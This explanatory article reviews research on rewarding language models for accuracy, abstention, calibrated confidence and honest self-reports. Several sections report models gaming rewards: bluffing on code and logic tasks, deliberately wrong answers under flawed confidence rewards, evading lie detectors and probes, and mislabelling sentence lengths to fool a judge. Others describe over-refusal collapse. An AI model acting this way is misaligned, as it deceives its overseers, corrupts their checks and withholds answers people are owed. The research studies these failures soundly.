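OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports large reductions in hallucination but gives few details of the training behind them. It says one focus of training was reducing factual errors, both when the model browses the web and when it answers from memory. The section on hallucinations explains how OpenAI measured the result, but not whether a fact checker supplied the reward. By contrast, the section on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, says that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

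OpenAI had a language model with web access check answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for factual errors. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found that the model was often right when they disagreed. The results appear in the same card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
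|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, the earlier reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, the earlier fast model | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors than their predecessors, but also somewhat fewer correct claims. The loss of detail was small compared with the drop in errors, at least for the reasoning version. These figures also show that a reasoning model can be more accurate than a fast one, although the two reasoning models that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested were not. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the models had no web access. In that test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 40%, compared with 46% for o3.

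Later documents add little about the training. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the company's safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning in general terms, such as learning to recognize mistakes, and does not mention a reward for factual accuracy. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

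## How should the reward treat "I don't know"?

The usual reward for reasoning models gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so training pushes the model to guess. Subtracting points for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile when a guess would probably be wrong. Models trained this way make far fewer false statements, but some learn to decline almost every question. Two alternatives avoid scoring "I don't know" at all. The model can state its confidence with every answer, or a separate program can withhold doubtful answers.

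### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than a blank. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever the student believes about the answer.

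Most tests of language models work like this exam. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. If two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect little from adding new hallucination tests while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

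Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting points for errors, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error costs $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

This is above 0 only when $p > \frac{c}{1+c}$, so the penalty sets a confidence threshold for answering.

| Cost of an error, $c$ | Answer if confidence is above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
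|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues instead calculate the penalty from the threshold $t$, as $t/(1-t)$. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) They want benchmarks to state the threshold in the prompt so that one model can do well at every threshold. For example, a model that is 60% confident in its answer would give it when the threshold is 50% and decline when it is 90%. If the prompt omits the threshold, a cautious model can be best under one penalty and a bold model under another.

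### The hallucination tax

As this argument implies, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward makes models less likely to say "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition math problems and then gave them questions that have no answer. The models had permission to reply "I don't know". After training, they declined at most 16% of the questions in any test set, and usually 2% or less. For some models, training cut the refusal rate by more than 80%.

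One test problem describes a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard but leaves out where they start. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37.

To reduce this tax, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model a point for declining to answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by deleting a key condition or making it vague. The table compares training with and without the unanswerable problems.

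| Model | Declined, unanswerable math | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Solved, grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The three larger models practised only on math, but they also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The answerable test questions were all math, so we can't tell whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, but by only 1 or 2 points on olympiad problems. Some of this loss may come from faulty training data, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's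 "unanswerable" problems were not valid.

Mixing unanswerable questions into training can also have erratic effects. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that search Wikipedia before answering. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model trained from scratch declined 52% of ordinary test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. A model that had first imitated a stronger one declined only 2%.

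*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives a model 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, and a full point if it also identifies what is missing. For example, if a problem asks for $x^2 + y$ and never defines $y$, the model has to point that out. It loses a point for declining an answerable question. The resulting model, with 3 billion parameters, was about as good as the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at handling unanswerable questions.

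### Finding the questions that a particular model can't answer

Nobody can answer a question with a missing condition. Most hallucinations concern facts that somebody knows but the model never learned, and those differ from model to model. Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, introduced, finds them by sampling. The model answers each question several times, and a program compares the answers with the known one. It then forms a preference pair:

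- If every answer is right, a correct answer is better than a refusal.
- If only some are right, a correct answer is better than a wrong one.
- If none are right, a refusal is better than a wrong answer.

A reward model learns from these pairs, and PPO trains the policy on its scores. For prompts without known answers, agreement among samples replaces correctness, and a refusal is preferred unless more than half of them give the same answer.

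Xu and colleagues applied RLKF to Meta's Llama 2 Chat 7B. On trivia questions, wrong answers fell by about 21 percentage points, from 38.8% to 18.1%, while correct answers fell by about 9 points, from 58.9% to 50.1%. On arithmetic, the model trained with RLKF answered 11.9% of questions wrongly, compared with 31.0% when the same model was instead instructed to be cautious, and it also gave more correct answers.

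The researchers also tried a simpler reward on the arithmetic questions, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. This reward led to 32.4% wrong answers, only a little better than the cautious instruction. Two years later, the same three values worked much better in TruthRL, which used GRPO and newer models.

### TruthRL

In GRPO, the reward for abstaining matters most when it separates two responses that would otherwise tie. Wei and colleagues give the example of a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. A binary reward gives both −1, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With TruthRL's three-valued reward, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are

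$$\frac{0-(-0.5)}{0.5} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-1-(-0.5)}{0.5} = -1$$

If the group instead contains one correct answer and one abstention, the correct answer gets +1 and the abstention gets −1. So the same reward encourages abstaining on questions where the model's attempts fail and discourages it where they succeed. The penalty for an error is 1 point, so the formula above gives a threshold of 50%.

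Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without letting it look anything up. The table shows the averages. The last column is the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
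| Supervised tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 42% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

TruthRL cut hallucinations from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Supervised tuning with "I don't know" labels made the model abstain nearly as often, but its remaining answers were no more reliable than the untrained model's. The tuned model had learned to abstain often without learning which questions to skip.

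The accuracy lost by abstaining looks larger when TruthRL is compared with GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers. That binary reward raised accuracy to 36.7%, nearly 6 points higher than TruthRL. TruthRL also did worse on Qwen2.5-7B, where hallucinations fell from 61.4% to 12.9% but accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, a loss of almost a fifth of the correct answers.

Both RLKF's main version and TruthRL need questions with known answers. They use the model's own samples to determine which questions it should decline, but they judge whether those samples are correct using answers from outside the model.

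### How models learn to decline everything

Wei and colleagues rate models by accuracy minus hallucination rate. The untrained Llama scores −20.9, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 0. Always abstaining is therefore a large and easy improvement, and training can get stuck there.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the three-valued reward on Natural Questions. Abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstentions always had the positive advantage. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

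Even a tiny reward for declining can cause the collapse. In the experiments with search, Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.05 for declining. In theory, declining gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is below 5%. But a model trained from scratch declined 99.9% of the questions, although without that reward it answered 49% correctly. GRPO's normalization probably contributes. In a group with four errors and four refusals, the refusals have an advantage of +1 whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.9. The model that had first imitated a stronger one did not collapse even when the reward for declining was 0.8, perhaps because its groups contained correct answers from the start.

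Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why the KL penalty doesn't pull such a model back. Their simplified model answers a question with probability $a = \sigma(v)$, where $v$ starts at $v_0$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $c$, training changes $v$ at a rate of

$$a(1-a)\,\left[\,p - c(1-p) \;-\; \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\right]$$

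The first part of the bracket is the average score for answering, and the second is the KL penalty's pull towards the starting point. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.001 at 0.1%. So as the model stops answering, the reward for good answers and the pull back to its old behaviour both weaken.

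If the model could adjust $v$ separately for each question, it would still settle close to the right threshold. The collapse happens only when questions share parameters, so that learning to decline hard questions also makes the model decline easy ones. It also requires that answering everything loses points on average. With $c = 1$ and 30% accuracy, for example, a model that always answers averages $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points. As it learns to decline every question, its average rises to 0, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

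Within ten training steps, the penalty stopped a language model with 1.5 billion parameters from answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to recover. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. The collapse isn't inevitable, since Wei and colleagues' Llama still attempted about half the questions.

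The same analysis shows that group normalization can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group of eight has seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is wrong, its advantage is $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. If it is right, its advantage is +2.65. Training then favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty meant to require 90%.

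### Repairs that adjust the reward for abstaining

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on whether the group contains a correct response. If it does, abstaining loses a point, just as an error does. If it doesn't, abstaining gains a point. To keep the model from rushing to abstain early on, training begins with a stage in which part of the data uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On that part, groups without a correct answer have no effect on training.

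The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

KARL gave more correct answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones, and a slightly smaller share of its answers was right. It may answer more often without being any better at choosing which questions to answer. Its rule also encourages some guesses that are unlikely to be right. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight attempts includes at least one correct answer $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$ of the time, and the reward then treats abstaining as an error.

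*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of correct answers among a group's attempts, $\hat{p}$, rather than only whether any attempt is correct. It computes the advantages as in TruthRL and then adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to those of the abstentions. Their advantages rise by 0.6 if one attempt in five is right and fall by 0.6 if four in five are. The break-even point stays at 50%, but the pressure on either side of it is stronger. Changing the reward instead would shift the group's average and weaken the signal for correct answers. In a test of that version, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

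The evidence for TIAR is weak. It beat the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was nearly identical. Each result comes from one short training run. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 times its strength made both abstention and accuracy collapse, which suggests that the method is fragile.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues set a separate reward for declining each question, based on an earlier estimate of how often the model answers it correctly. They lower that reward whenever the model declines more than expected. At their best setting, the model trained from scratch declined 25% of questions instead of nearly all of them. The model that had first imitated a stronger one was right in 66% of the answers it gave, up from 56%, and its overall accuracy fell by only 2 points. The estimates require an extra pass over the training questions with a model that has already learned to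 search.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Che and colleagues propose a more basic fix: removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and states how confident it is, and the developer later hides answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The training then has to reward the model for reporting its confidence honestly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built such a reward, called RLCR. It adds the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, to the usual point for a correct answer. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence of $q$, the reward is

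$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer therefore earns $1 - (1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 100% gives 0.40. When the model states the true probability, its average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

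Without the point for correctness, the Brier score would favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% would average $-0.7 \times 0.3 = -0.21$, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get 0, the highest possible score.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model was often missing evidence. Calibration error is again the gap between confidence and accuracy. The other tests cover trivia, science, math and everyday knowledge.

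| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, though accuracy was about 1 point lower. On other tests, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original error. The remaining gap between stated confidence and accuracy on those tests averaged 21 points, which is still too large for a user to rely on the stated confidence.

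After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, which means it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR the AUROC was 0.69, which is only moderately good, so a developer who hides low-confidence answers will still hide many correct ones and show many wrong ones.

### Which confidence rewards invite cheating?

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when a confidence reward favors deliberate errors. One example replaces the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, an honest answer then averages $0.6 + 0.6\log 0.6 + 0.4\log 0.4 \approx -0.07$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence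 near 0 gets about 0. Giving the Brier term more weight than the point for correctness creates the same problem. At double weight, deliberate errors earn more reward than honest answers on any question where the chance of being right is below 50%.

In their experiments, models trained with such rewards did learn to fail selectively on some datasets, while rewards that met the conditions resisted this. The conditions also connect confidence rewards to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Stating 70% confidence amounts to agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and to abstain at every threshold above it. If the reward averages the penalized scores over all thresholds $t$, with a weight of $2(1-t)$, a correct answer earns

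$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so RLCR trains a model for every penalty at once, with more weight on the lenient ones, whereas TruthRL trains it for a single threshold of 50%.

Other weights push the remaining errors in a chosen direction. With equal weight on all thresholds, a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Tan and colleagues found that rewards of this kind tended to make models less confident than the alternatives did. That may be worthwhile where a confident error does serious harm.

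### Does a model need to learn to abstain?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, question whether abstention should be part of training. They first point out that comparisons like those above can mislead, because a model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining questions at random. A fair test has to compare two methods when they answer the same share of questions.

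They compared TruthRL with its own starting model plus a filter, which withheld the least confident answers so that both systems answered equally often. TruthRL still made fewer errors. But when the filter used semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, it chose what to withhold as well as TruthRL did. The starting model would have been wrong on 84.6% of the questions the filter withheld and 84.3% of those TruthRL declined. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary training for accuracy can also achieve.

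The alternative, TAPS, trains the model to answer and decides when to abstain in separate steps. GRPO first trains the model with a plain right-or-wrong reward. A probe on the model's activations then estimates the chance that each answer is right, and the system replaces answers below a chosen threshold with an abstention. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS's error rate among answered questions was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same rate of answering, and 8.1 points lower than that of supervised tuning with "I don't know" labels.

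TAPS has only a small lead over TruthRL and won just 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two are roughly equal in accuracy. TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because a developer can make it more cautious by moving the threshold, without retraining. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed the share of questions it answered, even though each reward should in theory set a different threshold. Models trained by GRPO therefore don't reliably follow the formula that motivates the method.

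TAPS also has drawbacks. Training gives the underlying model no incentive to decline, so it guesses freely, and anyone who runs it without the filter gets those guesses. The probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards. The filter also withholds whole answers, which works for a question about one birthday. But in a biography with two doubtful claims out of twenty, it would have to either discard the eighteen good claims or let the two doubtful ones through.

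## Can training reward honesty as well as accuracy?

Training can reward honesty only indirectly, because nobody can directly check what a model believes. Researchers have trained models to decline questions they usually get wrong, to write text that a probe classifies as accurate, and to report truthfully on their own conduct. The first two methods have mainly reduced factual errors. Self-reports have mainly revealed when models broke instructions or pursued hidden aims, and they help much less when a model is sincerely mistaken.

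### Truth and sincerity as targets

The table shows how a reward for truth and a reward for sincerity (saying what one believes) score four answers to the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?"

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes it | It believes Paris and says Paris. Both rewards pay. | It believes Lyon and says Lyon. Only the reward for sincerity pays. |
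| The model doesn't believe it | It believes Lyon and says Paris. Only the reward for truth pays. | It believes Paris and says Lyon. Neither reward pays. |

Hallucinations can fall in either row of the right-hand column. Some are sincere mistakes, while others are inventions about things the model has no beliefs about. Lies appear only in the bottom row, and they are common when a prompt creates pressure to lie. In tests of leading models from early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%.

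*Truthful AI* recommends truth, rather than sincerity, as the main standard for what AI systems say. A checker can compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. A developer could also escape a sincerity check by building a system whose beliefs nobody can read. Rewarding sincerity can also backfire. If training rewards an AI sales assistant both for calling a product safe and for believing what it says, training can satisfy both demands by making the assistant believe the product is safe. *Truthful AI* calls this "strategic delusion". To allow for honest mistakes, the paper would penalize only falsehoods that current AI systems should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false.

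Honesty has the advantage that a model can always achieve it, however little it knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to Lyon and 0.3 to Paris is therefore honest if it says Lyon.

Under this definition, a reward for truth also encourages sincerity as long as the checker is always right. In the example, the model's expected reward is 0.6 points for saying Lyon and 0.3 for saying Paris, so the sincere answer maximizes its expected reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

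### When a reward for truth favors insincerity

A model is rewarded for what the checker accepts, which isn't always what is true. Suppose a model is 80% sure that Ma was born in Paris, but the checker relies on a web page that gives Lyon. Answering Lyon gets more reward, and a model that has learned from earlier rewards to expect this may answer Lyon even though it considers that false. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, because it predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs.

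If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model trained on its verdicts becomes an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers it expects the evaluator to accept. If the evaluator is perfect during training but makes mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, because honest answers and simulated verdicts earn the same reward until the evaluator errs. The proofs of these two results assume ideal agents that act optimally in every situation, so they show what training can't guarantee, not how often it fails. Still, automated fact checkers make some predictable mistakes, such as rejecting true claims that are hard to find online.

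Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced this kind of insincerity on purpose. In one task, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns $r$ points if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ points without any check. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, the honest answer pays better on average only when

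$$p\,r > b$$

For one coding model, $p$ was 0.735 before training, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$. This rule predicted well whether models stayed honest, although some models just below the threshold recovered because practice improved their success rate.

The researchers also used a logic task in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given rules. Ten of the models trained on the easier version ended up bluffing almost every time. In these models, a probe fitted before the training still distinguished cases where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. However, its scores had shifted, so its original cutoff would have misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases that the models bluffed about. The models still encoded whether the conclusion followed, even though their answers no longer reflected it, so their bluffing was closer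 to deception than to ignorance.

The experiments used small models and tasks with exact answers, so they don't show how often factuality training has this effect. But a fact checker creates a similar incentive when it accepts invented details that its documents don't mention.

### Alignment for Honesty: training a model to admit ignorance

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, take their definition from Confucius: an honest model answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't. Since they couldn't observe knowledge directly, they estimated it from the model's answers. Llama-2-Chat 13B answered each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times, and the share of correct answers determined what the model would learn to say. They compared three ways of writing the training examples:

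- **Absolute.** If at least one of the ten answers is right, the model learns to give a correct answer. Otherwise it learns to say that it can't answer.
- **Confidence.** The division is the same, but correct answers begin with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident".
- **Multisample.** All ten answers become training examples, with an admission of ignorance in place of each wrong one. A question with nine right answers and one wrong one produces nine answers and one refusal.

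All three use supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. To measure the results, Yang and colleagues defined two scores. Prudence is the share of questions declined among those that neither the original nor the trained model answers correctly. Over-conservativeness is the share declined among those that the original model answered correctly. The honesty score combines them:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\right)$$

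A model that never declines scores 50%, and so does one that always declines.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

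Multisample had the highest honesty score but lost almost 5 points of accuracy. Stating confidence in words scored nearly as high with almost no loss of accuracy. The training also carried over to new questions. When asked about scientific papers published after its training data ended, the multisample version declined to answer 86% of the time, while the original model never declined. On another set of general questions, however, the multisample version declined 24% of those the original model had answered correctly. GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness on other tasks barely changed.

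The method treats every wrong answer as a sign of ignorance. If a model answers "Lyon" all ten times, it is probably sincere, but it is still trained to say that it doesn't know. The training therefore discourages honest mistakes as well as guesses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and assume that wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions are more often invented than believed. Their results are evidence that a model can learn to make fewer factual errors by admitting ignorance, which TruthRL later taught with a reward. Because the study leaves out lying, the results provide little evidence about deception.

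### Features as Rewards: reading the reward from activations

A model's activations may offer a closer view of its beliefs than its answers do. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to train Google's Gemma-3-12B. The team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their method has five steps:

1. Gemma answers prompts that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marks the claims and labels each one as supported or hallucinated. It also grades examples of Gemma's attempts to fix its errors. These labels serve to train four probes.
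2. During reinforcement learning, one probe reads the activations to find where each claim in a new answer begins and ends. Another estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated.
3. When that probability is high, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable response.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response, and a reward probe scores the copy's activations. One reward probe handles retractions and the other handles corrections.
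5. The program multiplies the probe's score by ratings for clarity and relevance, which the original Gemma supplies. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

For example, if Gemma has written that Ma was born in Lyon, a good retraction would identify the birthplace as doubtful, and a good correction would replace Lyon with Paris without adding a new error.

The complete system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. If the original model made 100 false claims, the reduction would break down as follows:

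| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims even without the probes | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the claims they address | 13 |
| **Total** | **58** |

The trained model alone achieves only the 10-point reduction. The other 48 points require running the probes while the model writes, and the headline result also uses the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each response. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 35-point effect. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the research, the untrained Gemma achieved a 24.9-point reduction in the same way when it inserted its own corrections.

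The trained model achieved the 10-point reduction while making almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6). Quality did not visibly fall either, as Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 paired comparisons.

The system's main weakness is that it misses many errors. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. It therefore resolved only about a third of all its hallucinations.

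Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Prasad and colleagues also sampled 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the ones the probes chose were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often than the ones Gemma rated highest on a scale from 1 to 10. This is further evidence that a model's activations contain information about its errors that it doesn't use when asked for a verdict.

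The method still depends on outside knowledge. The probes use information in Gemma's activations, but they were trained on Gemini's labels to recognize which patterns go with true claims. Gemini also evaluated the final results with the same prompts and tools, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both training and evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

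Prasad and colleagues describe the probes as reading the model's beliefs, but the labels record whether claims agree with web sources. Training therefore rewards truth, using the model's internal state as evidence. The experiments measure factual errors in ordinary answers and don't test whether the model becomes less willing to lie.

### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

A model can hack a reward based on a probe, just as it can hack other rewards. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate, the KL penalty was strong, and the model explored little during training.

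To prevent evasion, the reward probes in the Gemma experiment read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. The trained model therefore could not raise its score by changing its own activations while writing the same text. It could still have found wording that misled the probes, but there was little sign of this. After training, the probes also chose responses equally well whether they used the trained model's activations or the copy's. Goodfire concludes that changing behavior was easier for the model than changing its representations. But the training lasted only about 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that more optimization might change the result.

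*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) supports the decision to keep training updates away from the probe. In its experiments on reward hacking, the updates acted directly on the activations that a probe was reading. The original probe became much less reliable, even where the training stopped the hacking. A newly fitted linear probe could detect the hacking again, so the information was still there in a different form.

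### Confessions: a separate reward for an honest report

Another approach rewards the model for describing its behaviour honestly, without trying to change the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a new prompt to write a report that lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way.

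A separate reward model scores only the report. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that reports its own cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

Suppose a model has earned 1 point by tricking a test and can earn another by convincing a judge that its account of what it did is honest. If an honest confession convinces the judge 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, the model averages 1.9 points in total by confessing and 1.5 by denying. If confessing also canceled the original point, the model would average only 0.9 by confessing, and lying would earn more points.

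*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. A model that cheated can show how it did so, which takes less effort than inventing a consistent cover story. A judge can also confirm a specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults, so it doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model misbehaved.

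OpenAI tested this reasoning with a deliberately weak judge. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge, which counted poorly, often accepted this. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting violations in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

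Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke instructions in half the cases, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations, but if it broke them in a tenth of cases, it failed to confess to 44%.

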